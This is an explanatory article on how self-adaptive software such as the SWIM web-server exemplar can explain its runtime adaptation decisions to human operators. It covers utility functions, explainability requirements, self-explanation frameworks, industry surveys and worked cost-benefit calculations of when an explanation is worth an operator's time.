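# Explaining runtime adaptation decisions to operators of self-adaptive software

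## Self-adaptive software and what its operators need to know

Self-adaptive software changes its own structure or settings while it runs to keep meeting its goals when conditions change. For example, a web shop might rent extra servers on a busy evening and give them back at midnight. A human operator is still responsible for the shop and can accept, correct or override what the software does, but often sees only the change, not the reason for it. Researchers have therefore built methods that generate explanations of adaptation decisions, and have begun to test whether these explanations help operators understand more and catch more wrong decisions, or merely lead them to trust the system more.

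The idea of software that manages itself took shape at IBM, where Kephart and Chess (2003) argued in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that computing systems would soon be too complex for even the most skilled staff to install and tune. They proposed that administrators set high-level objectives and leave the details to the software. *Preliminary Results of a Survey on the Use of Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022) drew on 62 practitioners who had worked with such systems. Of these, 79% used self-adaptation to optimise performance and automate tasks, and 31 of the 58 who described its benefits named savings in costs or resources.

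### SWIM and its two controls

Researchers compare adaptation methods on shared test systems called exemplars. One exemplar, SWIM, simulates a website where a load balancer passes each request to one of several web servers, and it replays recorded traffic, such as that of the 1998 World Cup website. Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan (2018) built it because real web servers are expensive to set up and no two experiments on them run under exactly the same conditions. SWIM simulates 18 hours of traffic, with 29 million requests to 60 servers, in five minutes on a laptop.

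An adaptation method has two controls. It can add or remove servers, and it can move a "dimmer" between 0 and 1, which sets the share of pages that carry optional content such as product recommendations. The dimmer comes from *Brownout* (Klein, Maggio and colleagues, 2014), which is named after the voltage drops that electricity companies use to prevent a blackout. For each request, the application runs its recommendation engine with a probability equal to the dimmer's value. Recommendations bring in money but take a lot of computation. On a test auction site, switching them off altogether let the site handle 20 times as many users before it became overloaded. An automatic dimmer let it handle about ten times the original number and still show recommendations whenever it had spare capacity.

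A new dimmer setting takes effect at once, but a new server has to boot first. *Comparing Model-Based Predictive Approaches to Self-Adaptation* (Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2017) simulated average boot times of 60 and 180 seconds.

### One rise in traffic

The standard control loop for such systems is MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge). Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use a traffic spike in SWIM as the running example for *POLARIS*, a controller built around large language models. Suppose, using their numbers, that two of the three permitted servers are running and every page carries recommendations.

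1. Monitor: the loop collects the request rate, the response time, the load on each server and the current settings. The average response time has climbed to 900 milliseconds.
2. Analyse: the loop compares this with the limit of 750 milliseconds and registers a violation.
3. Plan: it selects a tactic, meaning one of the actions open to it. It could lower the dimmer, add a server, do both or do nothing. A fast rule in POLARIS sets the dimmer to 70%.
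4. Execute: the command goes to SWIM, fewer pages carry recommendations, and the response time drops.

All four steps use the shared knowledge, which includes the server limit, the goals and the record of recent actions. Once the site is stable, a slower part of POLARIS simulates adding a third server, predicts that the response time would stay under its limit with the dimmer back at 1.0, and adds the server.

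An operator who looks at the screen between those two actions sees that traffic is up, the dimmer is down, and the server count has not changed, although a third server is available. The shop is giving up revenue at its busiest moment, and the operator needs to know why the system has not taken the obvious step of adding the server.

Several things could explain why the controller has not added a server. It may have forecast that the spike will end before a new server could finish booting. Moreno and colleagues warn that a purely reactive controller can start machines for a spike that is over by the time they are ready. Its objective may count a server as costing more than the recommendations earn. It may adjust the dimmer first and add servers only if the overload persists, as the instructions to the language model in POLARIS require. Or the forecast may be wrong. In one World Cup run by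 Moreno and colleagues, the response time exceeded the limit 4,680 seconds in, probably because the traffic predictor missed a rapid rise, which delayed the addition of a server. An operator should leave the system alone if it has correctly forecast a short spike and override it if the forecast is wrong, but the screen looks the same in both cases.

An adaptation can also work in a way that few operators would have predicted. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2022) show a SWIM run in which the controller cut the servers from ten to eight and lowered the dimmer from 0.1 to 0 while requests were increasing. User satisfaction dipped when the servers were removed, then recovered and settled at a high level.

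### How a utility function settles the choice

A controller choosing between lowering the dimmer and adding a server has to trade response time against revenue and cost. A utility function does this by weighting these concerns and combining them into one score to maximise. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. For a similar simulated news site, *Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon* (2021) weights response time at 0.4 and cost at 0.3, and divides the remaining weight between content quality and server utilisation.

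The weights alone can determine which option the system chooses. The table shows a score for each option in the SWIM example, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), on each of the three concerns. The new server scores only moderately well on response time because pages stay slow while it boots. The scores are invented, but the two sets of weights come from *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation*, in which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran SWIM with equal weights in normal traffic and switched at peak times to 0.6 for revenue and 0.2 each for timeouts and cost.

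| Option | Response time | Revenue | Cost | Total, equal weights | Total, peak weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the dimmer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | **0.73** | 0.68 |
| Add a server | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | **0.82** |
| Change nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The controller lowers the dimmer under equal weights but adds a server under peak weights, which also move "change nothing" from last place to second. An operator who has watched the controller handle every rise in traffic since the morning by adjusting the dimmer will see a server start instead, and a chart of traffic and response times doesn't show that the weights have changed.

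Not every utility function lets one concern buy off another. The one that Moreno and colleagues used for SWIM has a strict order. As long as the average response time stays within the limit of 0.75 seconds, the score for an interval is the revenue:

revenue = τ · a · (d · R_O + (1 − d) · R_M)

Here τ is the length of the interval, a the request rate, d the dimmer value, and R_O and R_M the income from a page with and without optional content. Unused servers add a bonus to the score, but only when revenue is at its maximum (d = 1). Above the time limit, the revenue disappears and a penalty can replace it. So under this function, saving the price of a server can never justify a lower dimmer. "Servers are expensive" would therefore be a false explanation of why the dimmer fell, though it might well be true if the function were a weighted sum.

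A controller that followed the utility function exactly could also have made a heavy overload worse. If every configuration missed the time limit, the function could have given the highest score to the one with the fewest servers, because it was the cheapest. Removing servers from an overloaded site makes the backlog grow faster, so Moreno and colleagues added an exception to the version of the function that the controller uses.

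Operators also cannot tell from a good total score what sort of behaviour to expect. Moreno and colleagues ran two controllers on the same recorded traffic: CobRA, which uses control theory, and PLA, which plans using a forecast. Their total scores were about 1% apart, at 5,378 and 5,306. Yet CobRA put optional content on 89% of pages and served 3.3% of requests late, while PLA put it on 69% and served 0.6% late. Pandey and colleagues compared more controllers on that traffic, and the share of pages with optional content ranged from about 16% to 95%.

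### States, actions, policies and rewards

The machine learning terms "state", "action" and "policy" come up often in this field. A state is the situation at one moment, as the monitoring describes it. In SWIM, it includes the request rate, the response time and the number of servers. An action is anything the controller can do in that state, including leaving everything as it is. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. For example, one of SWIM's sample controllers has a policy that anyone can read, which is to remove a server if the response time is below the limit, the dimmer is at its maximum and more than one server's worth of capacity is spare.

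In reinforcement learning, the controller learns its policy rather than following one written by a person. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions with the highest expected total reward over time. In the SWIM set-up of Metzger and colleagues, the reward is 4 times a user-satisfaction score plus 2 times revenue plus a cost score, minus 0.1 for any action that changes something. The deduction discourages jerky behaviour, so a server count that stays flat may reflect a small built-in preference for doing nothing.

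A controller with a learned policy is much harder to examine than one with written rules, because the policy is stored in the weights of a neural network, where no one can trace how it produced a particular decision. People still write the reward function by hand and, as Metzger and colleagues point out, they can get it wrong.

### Operators, developers and end users

The shopper whose page loads without recommendations is an end user and probably never notices. The developer writes the controller and its reward function, and may spend a day working out why it removed two servers. The operator looks after the running system and has perhaps a minute in which intervening would still help. An explanation that suits one may be useless to another, so it matters whom a study recruits. Metzger and colleagues, for instance, tested their SWIM explanations on 54 software engineers, who stood in for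 developers.

Operators can be in the loop or on the loop. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) separates the managed system, which serves the users, from the managing system, which contains the feedback loop. A human in the loop carries out part of the managing system's work. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) considers physical changes that software cannot make, such as plugging in a new machine for a website. A human on the loop watches and steps in only when necessary. In *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020), this operator supervises, intervenes in questionable decisions, and may notice problems the system has no record of. An operator in the loop needs to understand a request well enough to carry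 it out properly, while one on the loop must first identify the minority of decisions that are questionable.

In their original vision, Kephart and Chess expected software to begin by collecting information, then suggest actions, and then take over more of the lower-level decisions as people came to trust it. Administrators would eventually care about the details as little as they care about how a phone call is routed. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues (2022) observe that MAPE-K has traditionally left humans out of decision-making, and that including them is still a research problem. They add that full autonomy is sometimes infeasible, because real problems are complex, outcomes can be dangerous, and the system's preferences may differ from those of its users.

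### What an operator may ask

Faced with the fallen dimmer, an operator might ask any of five questions, and they call for different information.

Operators who ask "Why this?" need to know the goal behind the action and the measurements that led to it, such as a response time of 900 milliseconds against a limit of 750. Those who ask "Why not that?" need to know why the controller did not take a different action, such as adding a server. A log of executed actions is not enough to answer the second question, because the answer depends on how the alternative would have scored.

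"Why now?" is easy to answer when a measurement has crossed a threshold. Proactive controllers, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, act on a forecast before anything has gone wrong, so the operator sees no trigger for the change and needs to see the forecast too. In many systems, the answer to "What next?" is provisional. PLA and CobRA both plan a sequence of actions, carry out only the first, and plan again in the next period with fresh measurements, so a third server in the current plan may no longer be in it a minute later.

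"Should I intervene?" is the hardest of the five questions. An explanation can describe exactly how the controller reached its decision, and the decision can still be bad because the forecast was wrong. The operator needs other information to check the decision against, such as knowing that a television advertisement is about to run and the traffic will not subside. An explanation that makes operators more confident without helping them check the decision increases trust but does not improve oversight, which is the ability to let right decisions stand and correct wrong ones in time.

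Two forms of explanation recur in the research. The first, contrastive explanation, compares the chosen action with an alternative in the same situation to show why the system chose it. For the SWIM decision under equal weights, it could read, "The controller lowered the dimmer rather than adding a server because faster pages and a lower server bill outweighed the lost revenue."

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. One for the same decision is "If revenue had carried a weight of 0.4 instead of one third, with the remainder split evenly, the controller would have added a server." (The totals would then be 0.73 for the server and 0.72 for the dimmer.) One decision usually has many true counterfactuals, so the designer of the explanation has to choose which one to show. A server that booted fast enough to score 0.9 on response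 time would also have changed this decision, but an operator can change a weight during a spike and can hardly change a boot time.

Authors do not always distinguish counterfactual from contrastive explanations. Metzger and colleagues use a template to generate sentences that give the action one goal alone would have favoured, the action the controller took, and the goal that outweighed the first goal. They call these sentences counterfactuals in their introduction and contrastive explanations where they present the template. "Contrastive" fits better, since the sentences mention no condition whose change would have reversed the decision.

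## Explainability as a requirement and how far systems meet it

An operator can find out why a controller did not add a server only if the system's developers built it to display that information. Developers record such goals as requirements. A functional requirement names something the software does, such as starting a server on command, while a non-functional requirement sets a standard for how well it works, such as keeping the average response time under 750 milliseconds. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, put explainability in the non-functional group, with the long-term aim of a standard certification process. They observed that people often demand explainability without making clear what they mean by it. One reason to demand it is that users who cannot see how a system works may distrust it or make serious mistakes in operating it,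 as Bohlender and Köhl (2019) warn.

### Who has to understand what

Köhl and colleagues built their definition from several parts, which Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, set beside later versions. A piece of information E explains a thing X, with respect to an aspect Y, for a target group G in a context C, if processing E in that context makes any representative R of the group understand that aspect of X. A system is explainable if some means M can produce such an E. For the fallen dimmer in SWIM, one could fill in the parts like this:

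| Part | Meaning | SWIM example |
|---|---|---|
| X | What needs explaining | The controller lowered the dimmer to 70% |
| Y | The aspect in question | Why it did not add a server |
| G | Target group | On-call operators |
| R | Representative of the group | An operator with the usual training |
| C | Context | A traffic spike, with about a minute to act |
| M | Means of producing the explanation | A module that turns the planner's scores into a sentence |

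It follows that no system is simply explainable. A log of planner scores might satisfy the definition for developers and fail it for operators.

Köhl had worked on an earlier version with four other researchers in January 2019, at a seminar on cyber-physical systems at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. In such systems, which include cars and power grids, software controls physical processes. The seminar's report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), gives the example of a navigation system that sends a driver off the freeway and back on at the next opportunity because it has received a message about an accident on the stretch in between. An engineer could learn everything from the message log. Most drivers could do nothing with the log, but a symbol on the map gives them the same information. The group therefore separated the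 information from its representation. A team first has to get the right facts out of the system, then choose a form that suits the reader. The group added the "representative" so that one driver who cannot read maps would not make the system count as unexplainable.

All this depends on what "understand" means, which the Dagstuhl group deliberately left to psychology and cognitive science. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) kept the word in their definition because researchers can measure understanding with questionnaires and usability tests. They call a system explainable to an addressee, in a given context and with respect to a given aspect, if an explainer gives information that enables the addressee to understand that aspect.

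Leue and colleagues' basic definition requires only that an explanation contribute to understanding, since people often need several exchanges before something is clear. Their final definition also requires that the information be provably correct and the contribution measurable. They call an explanation correct if it follows from provably correct models of the system and its context.

Taken literally, this would disqualify many explanations that an operator of SWIM needs. Nobody can prove a traffic forecast correct, and Leue and colleagues concede that complete correctness is a problem for models of the context, which always idealise. A more workable condition would be fidelity, meaning that the explanation accurately reports the forecast the controller used and labels it as a forecast. The operator can then doubt the forecast and still trust the explanation.

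### Conflicts with other requirements

An explainability requirement competes with a system's other requirements. Chazette and colleagues reviewed 229 papers for effects of explainability on other qualities and discussed the results with seven requirements engineers. Their catalogue lists 57 qualities and marks the effect on each as positive, negative or both.

Generating explanations takes memory and computing time, and the extra components raise development costs and make maintenance harder. In SWIM, whoever changed the utility function would also have to check that the explanations still described it. Explanations can also disclose private data, trade secrets and details that help an attacker. If the shop publicly explained that its controller waits two minutes before adding a server, an attacker would know how long to keep up a burst of fake traffic.

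Other costs fall on the reader. Explanations can swamp people with information, take time to work through and distract them at a critical moment.

User effectiveness is the catalogue's most worrying entry for oversight. Explanations can help people make more accurate decisions, but Chazette and colleagues also found reports of explanations that led users to agree with incorrect suggestions. Based on the literature, they gave this quality both a plus and a minus, while the requirements engineers gave it only a plus. The catalogue also lists persuasiveness as a quality that explainability improves, because users become more likely to adopt the system's recommendations, but this helps an operator only when the recommendation is right. A team can use the catalogue as a reminder to look for this conflict, but cannot use it to estimate how many bad decisions an explanation would lead operators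 to accept, because it records only the direction of each effect.

### A testable requirement for the SWIM operator

A requirement such as "the system shall be explainable" is too vague to implement or test. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, say that an explainability requirement has to specify who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form, at what level of detail and the criteria for verifying it. A requirement that is too loose leads to results that are inconsistent or hard to validate, and one that is too strict may be impossible to implement. Köhl and colleagues had already suggested a fill-in sentence for writing such requirements. Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues, in *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, applied the idea to software that recognises the phases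 of a surgical operation, and found that their template made the project's existing requirements more complete.

Asking operators what they want explained is a risky way to fill in the details of an explainability requirement. Obaidi and colleagues point to a "why-not mentality", in which people who are asked whether they want an explanation tend to say yes because they do not think of the drawbacks. It seems safer to start from the mistake that the explanation should prevent.

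Leue and colleagues come close to this in a traffic-management example. An emergency driver approaching a junction he cannot see clearly asks the system for a fast and safe way through. They conclude that the explanation must be correct because he has to cross safely. Their imagined system also sends him live pictures of the junction so that he can check the route himself. The pictures matter more for oversight than the explanation, since they could reveal a mistake in the system's data.

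In SWIM, the mistakes to prevent are accepting a wrong forecast and overriding a right one. A requirement that covers both could read as follows (the numbers are invented, and a real team would set them by what an outage costs):

> When the controller lowers the dimmer although a permitted server is unused, the operations screen shall show, within five seconds and in at most 60 words, the measured response time and its limit, the traffic forecast for the time a new server takes to boot, and why adding a server scored lower. In a test, 20 on-call operators shall each judge 20 recorded decisions of this kind, ten sound and ten unsound, with 60 seconds per decision and a list of the day's advertising campaigns. On average, they shall leave at least nine of the ten sound decisions alone and override at least eight of the unsound ones.

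The test is feasible because SWIM replays recorded traffic, so the team can run each case with and without the extra server and sort the decisions into sound and unsound before any operator sees them. Operators can compare the forecast with the list of campaigns, which serves the same purpose as the live pictures.

The requirement has two pass marks because one overall score would hide blind acceptance. If only one decision in ten were unsound, an operator who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time. A second group of operators should judge the same decisions without the explanation, since the advertising list alone might be enough to pass. (Whether these are the best outcomes to measure is a question for the research on trust and oversight.)

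Operators cannot judge whether the displayed reason is the real one, so the team needs to check this separately. It could rerun the planner on the logged inputs and compare the scores with the displayed reason. That would catch a false reason, such as a message that attributes a decision to the price of servers when the controller uses the utility function of Moreno and colleagues.

A team may also be able to remove the need for an explanation. Obaidi and colleagues treat this as a separate type of explainability requirement, alongside explanations inside the application and direct replies to users. In SWIM, the screen could show the third server as "on hold until 20:04", so that many operators would not need to ask.

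There is little evidence yet that better-written requirements lead to better explanations. Obaidi and colleagues turned their guideline into a tool that uses a language model, and six requirements engineers wrote requirements 23.5% faster with it. Eighteen developers' quality ratings did not differ significantly between these requirements and ones written by hand, but the study did not build the explanations and test them on users.

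### MAB-EX: a loop that produces explanations

A second working group at the Dagstuhl seminar discussed how a cyber-physical system could explain itself. Eight of its nine members published a framework called MAB-EX later in 2019. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, build and explain, and the design follows the MAPE loop, with the difference that it ends in an explanation where MAPE ends in a change to the system. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, summarise the four steps, which would work roughly like this for the fallen dimmer:

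1. Monitor: the framework observes the system through sensors or logs. In SWIM, the log would have to include the controller's forecast and the score it gave to each option.
2. Analyse: it identifies the factors that account for the behaviour. Here these would be the response time of 900 milliseconds, the boot time of a new server and the forecast that the spike would be short.
3. Build: it constructs an explanation from an abstract model of how causes lead to effects in the system. More requests slowed the site, a lower dimmer speeds it up at once, and a server that takes three minutes to boot would arrive after a two-minute spike.
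4. Explain: it presents the result in a form that suits the recipient. The operator gets two sentences, a developer gets the full table of scores, and another program gets structured data.

The build step is the most delicate because an explanation can be only as good as the model behind it, and a controller that learns may drift away from the model that engineers built before launch. The operator would then read a sensible account of a policy that the controller no longer follows. Schwammberger, who co-authored the framework, has proposed causal diagrams that change while the system runs, which could reduce this problem. Michael and colleagues have proposed using a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of the system, to generate the explanations. Beyer and colleagues describe both proposals as mainly conceptual, and MAB-EX exists only as a partial prototype.

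### What existing systems can do

Beyer and colleagues searched four databases in April 2025 and found 507 records. They cut these to 154 by title, abstract and keywords, then to 105 by reading the full texts. Only 24 of the 105 met their definition of self-explainability, the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime.

By their definition, an explanation of behaviour must include the important features of the situation, at least one reason, and the steps that make up the behaviour. They therefore excluded popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which rank inputs by their influence on a result, because the user still has to work out the reason. They excluded plain logs for similar reasons. They interpreted "at runtime" more loosely, allowing forensic analysis long after the event, which might help a developer but would come too late for an operator dealing with a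 spike.

Beyer and colleagues then sorted the 24 approaches into levels, modeled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. Each level includes the abilities of those below it.

| Level | Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | Gives no explanation of its behaviour |
| 1 | Explainability | Has an explanation that someone can access at runtime |
| 2 | Self-explainability | Recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted |
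| 3 | Target-specific | Adapts explanations to groups such as users, developers or other systems |
| 4 | Adaptable | Improves its explanations or elaborates on them in response to questions |
| 5 | Full | Explains all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group |

Of the 24 approaches, 11 are concepts, including a proposal to explain behaviour from the system's goals. None of the 13 realised systems got beyond Level 2. Eight of them are at Level 1, so they would still need some work before they could explain anything unprompted. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge some flexibility in how they counted these.

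That leaves five working approaches at Level 2. They deal with a smart home, faults in a model car, an aircraft assembly line, a driving simulator and the detection of camouflaged objects, and none manages servers. The one for the model car uses a neural network to detect abnormal behaviour and match it to a list of causes it was trained on, so it has no ready explanation for a cause missing from the list.

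The text of the review describes MAB-EX's vision as the most ambitious of the 24 and rates it at Level 4, but the summary table rates it at Level 3. Both ratings describe what MAB-EX's designers hope to build.

The levels are a poor guide to how useful a system would be to an operator, because they rank systems by ability, not by accuracy or effect on decisions. A SWIM controller that accurately answered "Why not add a server?" whenever someone asked, but never volunteered an explanation, would stay at Level 1. Beyer and colleagues rank systems that explain only on request as no more than ready for self-explanation. Another controller could reach Level 4 with fluent, personalised answers that persuaded operators to accept bad forecasts.

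The ceiling at Level 2 also applies only to the papers that the search could find. Beyer and colleagues searched for words beginning with "self-expla", "self-interpreta", "self-diagno" or "self-reflect", together with "expla" and "system". Researchers who study adaptation often use other terms, such as "explainable" or "human on the loop". The 24 approaches in the review don't include Metzger and colleagues' SWIM explanations or Li and colleagues' work on when to explain a decision to an operator. The search found a 2019 paper on keeping a history of a self-adaptive system's decisions in order to explain them, but the reviewers excluded it. The search dates from April 2025, so it missed more than a year of work with language models, which only one of the 24 approaches uses. The review is good evidence that few systems explain themselves without being asked, but weaker evidence about how well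 adaptive systems can explain their decisions in general.

Probably more important, Beyer and colleagues found no standard, formal or customary, for evaluating self-explanations. Researchers chose whatever measure seemed to suit their case, such as readability, similarity to a reference explanation or fidelity. Many preferred scores that a computer can calculate, because studies with people are slow and expensive. In the usual user study, participants do a task with and without explanations, and the researchers either record their performance or ask whether the explanations helped. A system can score well on reported helpfulness and badly on performance. Each project therefore still has to decide what to measure, and how much is enough, to meet Leue and colleagues' requirement of a measurable contribution to understanding. Two systems that both meet it may have little in common.

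### What practitioners say about human involvement

Companies that use self-adaptation already ask people to supervise it, without waiting for systems that can explain themselves. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* by Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), which completes the preliminary survey from the same year, reports answers collected by July 2022 from 184 people in 21 countries, 100 of whom had worked with self-adaptive systems. Asked about most of the self-adaptive solutions in their organisation, 31 of the 100 called them semi-automated, 47 reported a mixture of semi-automated and fully automated, 19 said fully automated, and one chose "other" and described them as fully automated until the first incident.

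Twelve respondents described changes that people in their companies carry out, for instance after an engineer has approved the system's suggestion. Other companies expect to supervise the system only temporarily, and one respondent supervised it only "until confident".

The survey also asked practitioners how they make sure they can trust the systems they build. They mentioned extensive testing 58 times, runtime monitoring and alerts 27 times, human supervision 22 times and formal verification three times. The figures for testing and supervision may be too high, because the question gave those two as examples. Monitoring was not an example, so it may be more important in practice than its ranking suggests.

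The questionnaire had no question about explanations, and most respondents were not operators; the most common roles were programmer and project manager. Explanations might still reduce some of the risks they described, including wrong decisions based on faulty models, loss of manual control, and systems so complex that fewer people understand how they behave. One respondent raised a harder problem, that a series of automatic actions, each acceptable on its own, can cause a worse outage than the original fault. Correctly explaining each action might not prevent this, because the operator could approve them all.

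*Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) concludes that industry prefers humans on the loop rather than involved in every decision, so that people do not become a bottleneck. An operator who had to read an explanation of every dimmer change would become a bottleneck or soon stop reading. Twenty participants at a research conference drew up the guidelines from 113 practitioners' answers to an earlier stage of the same survey, so the guidelines are an interpretation of that evidence and not a second source.

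## Calculating when an explanation is worth the operator's time

An operator who has no time to read about every dimmer change needs the system to pick out the ones that matter. Developers could write a rule in advance, such as "explain whenever the controller removes a server". David Garlan's group at Carnegie Mellon University instead let the planner decide. In *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020), explanation is a tactic that the planner can include in a strategy or leave out. The planner compares "lower the dimmer and explain" with "lower the dimmer" in the same way as it compares lowering the dimmer with adding a server.

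### What an explanation buys and what it costs

Most tactics change the managed system, but an explanation affects only the operator. It leaves the servers and the dimmer unchanged, so its benefit depends entirely on what the operator does next. If the operator would have correctly left the decision alone with or without the explanation, then the explanation took time and had no benefit.

*Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) builds a formal framework on this idea for an operator who supervises. It characterises an explanation by its content, effect and cost. For the fallen dimmer, the content might be the traffic forecast and the scores of the two options. The effect would be a better chance that the operator recognises a bad forecast. Li and colleagues name two costs, delayed action and the possibility of a bad judgement by the operator.

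Explanations with different content have different effects and take up different amounts of the operator's time, so the planner has to choose what kind of explanation to give as well as whether to give one. "Spike expected to end in two minutes" takes a few seconds to read and might let the operator catch most bad forecasts. The full table of scores might let the operator catch a few more but take a minute to read.

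How much harm a delay does depends on whether the system waits for the operator before it acts. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to turn. If the explanation comes before the turn, the driver can take the wheel, perhaps because the car has missed a pedestrian. But the survey warns that explaining every turn may be inappropriate, and that a system has to space out its explanations to avoid tiring the user.

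In SWIM, a controller can lower the dimmer first and explain afterwards, because the operator can reverse the change at once. If the controller removes a server before explaining why, the operator can't prevent a gap in capacity, because a replacement may take one to three minutes to boot. Explaining the removal beforehand delays the saving.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A wrong decision causes a loss of 100 if it stands and no loss if the operator catches it. Overriding a right decision causes a loss of 20. An explanation raises the chance that the operator catches a wrong decision from 0.3 to 0.7. It also gives the operator more to object to, which raises the chance of overriding a right decision from 0.02 to 0.05. The delay from reading the explanation causes a loss of 1.

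If 10% of decisions are wrong, the expected loss per decision without an explanation is 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 for wrong decisions the operator misses, plus 0.9 × 0.02 × 20 for correct decisions the operator overrides, or 7.36 in total. With an explanation, it is 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 + 1, or 4.90.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Expected loss without explanation | Expected loss with explanation | Gain from explaining |
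|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.36 | 4.90 | 2.46 |
| 4% | 3.18 | 3.16 | 0.02 |
| 2% | 1.79 | 2.58 | −0.79 |

The same sum in general form is:

gain = p · (c₁ − c₀) · L − (1 − p) · (f₁ − f₀) · M − D

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, c₀ and c₁ are the operator's chances of catching a wrong decision without and with the explanation, and f₀ and f₁ are the corresponding chances of overriding a right one. L is the loss from a wrong decision that stands, M the loss from a wrongful override and D the loss from the delay. Setting the gain to zero and solving for p gives a break-even error rate of 3.9% in this example.

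So a reliable controller should explain itself less often than an unreliable one, even if its rare mistakes are just as serious. This is a slight concern because the operator of a reliable controller then gets little practice at judging its decisions.

The formula also covers the case that Chazette and colleagues found in the literature, in which explanations lead people to agree with incorrect suggestions. Suppose a fluent explanation lowers the catch rate from 0.3 to 0.2 and halves the rate of wrongful overrides to 0.01. Explaining produces a net loss at every error rate, and the loss grows with the error rate, from 0.9 per decision at 1% to 1.8 at 10%. A team that measured only how often operators accepted the system's decisions would see acceptance rise and might think the explanations were working.

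### From a single decision to a strategy

Special software becomes useful when explaining one decision affects what the operator can do about the next, but it isn't needed just to compare two columns in a table.

Suppose the controller has just made a decision with a 5% chance of being wrong. Explaining it would gain 0.43, but the operator would need a minute to read the explanation. There is a 30% chance that a decision with a 20% chance of being wrong will come up within that minute. Explaining that one would gain 6.52 if the operator were free to read it. Staying silent now therefore has an expected gain of 0.3 × 6.52, or about 1.96. This is more than 0.43, so the controller should hold back the first explanation, even though a fixed threshold at the break-even point of 3.9% would have triggered it.

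The calculation starts with the last decision and works backwards, using the value of each later situation to evaluate the choice before it. To do this for thousands of situations, researchers describe the system as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state after each action, and the rewards or penalties. In SWIM, the state would include whether the operator is busy, and "explain" would be one of the actions.

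A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes such a description and a precisely worded question and calculates the answer, along with the strategy, or policy, that achieves it. Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, gives two typical questions:

- Can players a and b, working together, reach success with a probability above 0.8?
- What is the largest expected reward that player a can secure on the way to success?

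The group uses the word "players" because it often models the situation as a stochastic game, in which the system, the operator and the environment take turns and chance affects the outcome. Li and colleagues used PRISM-games, a model checker for such games, in their work on operators who carry out adaptations. A game is useful when the environment may be hostile, because the modeller can look for a strategy that holds up against an attacker's best move without assigning probabilities to what the attacker will do. However, a strategy built for the worst case may be too cautious to do well on an ordinary busy evening.

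The model checker's answer is only as good as the model. In the example, it would find the break-even point for any catch rate a developer typed in, even an unrealistic one.

### When the operator does the work

Garlan's group was calculating when to involve people before it turned to explanations. In *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), Cámara, Moreno and Garlan studied software that collects readings from devices such as sensors on wind towers. When new devices join and the existing computers are full, the system has to bring another computer into service, which it can do in two ways.

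The automatic method is fast but can attach only the new devices to the new computer. The manual method is slow because an operator has to work out which devices need a place, decide which of them fit on the computers already running, restart the computers that take on new devices, and then set up the new machine. But the operator can also move existing devices around, which makes better use of the hardware. Neither method is always better, so the system needs a way to rank them.

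To do this, Cámara and colleagues added a model of the operator, adapted from earlier work on cyber security. Its three parts are opportunity, willingness and capability, which roughly cover whether the person is in a position to do the task, whether they will take it on, and how likely they are to succeed. Training, stress and fatigue affect the chance that the person starts the task, the chance that they succeed and the time they need. The system could then compare a person with an automatic procedure on the same scale.

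In their paper on operators who carry out changes, Li and colleagues model an explanation by how it affects the operator's ability to take part effectively. Their scenario is a news website with a surge in traffic, which could be a denial-of-service attack (a flood of requests that keeps real visitors from reaching the site) or real readers following a big story. According to Garlan and Schmerl, whether to explain in this scenario depends on the operator's capability and the resources needed to generate the explanation.

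Another invented example shows how those two factors interact. The site needs more capacity. An automatic change is worth 30. A machine that the operator connects by hand is worth 50 if the operator succeeds and 0 if not. A new operator succeeds 50% of the time without an explanation and 80% after reading one that covers what the machine is for and how the system would use it. An experienced operator succeeds 95% of the time without the explanation and 97% with it. Reading takes two minutes, and each minute of delay subtracts 2 while the site can still handle its load and 10 once it is overloaded.

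| Situation | Automatic change | Operator without explanation | Operator with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operator, site coping | 30 | 25 | **36** |
| Experienced operator, site coping | 30 | **47.5** | 44.5 |
| New operator, site overloaded | **30** | 25 | 20 |

In the first row, the explanation changes which adaptation is best, because the system should ask a new operator for help only if it also explains. The experienced operator is better off without the explanation. In the last row, the new operator needs the explanation as much as before, but the site cannot spare the two minutes, so the planner adapts the system without the operator's help.

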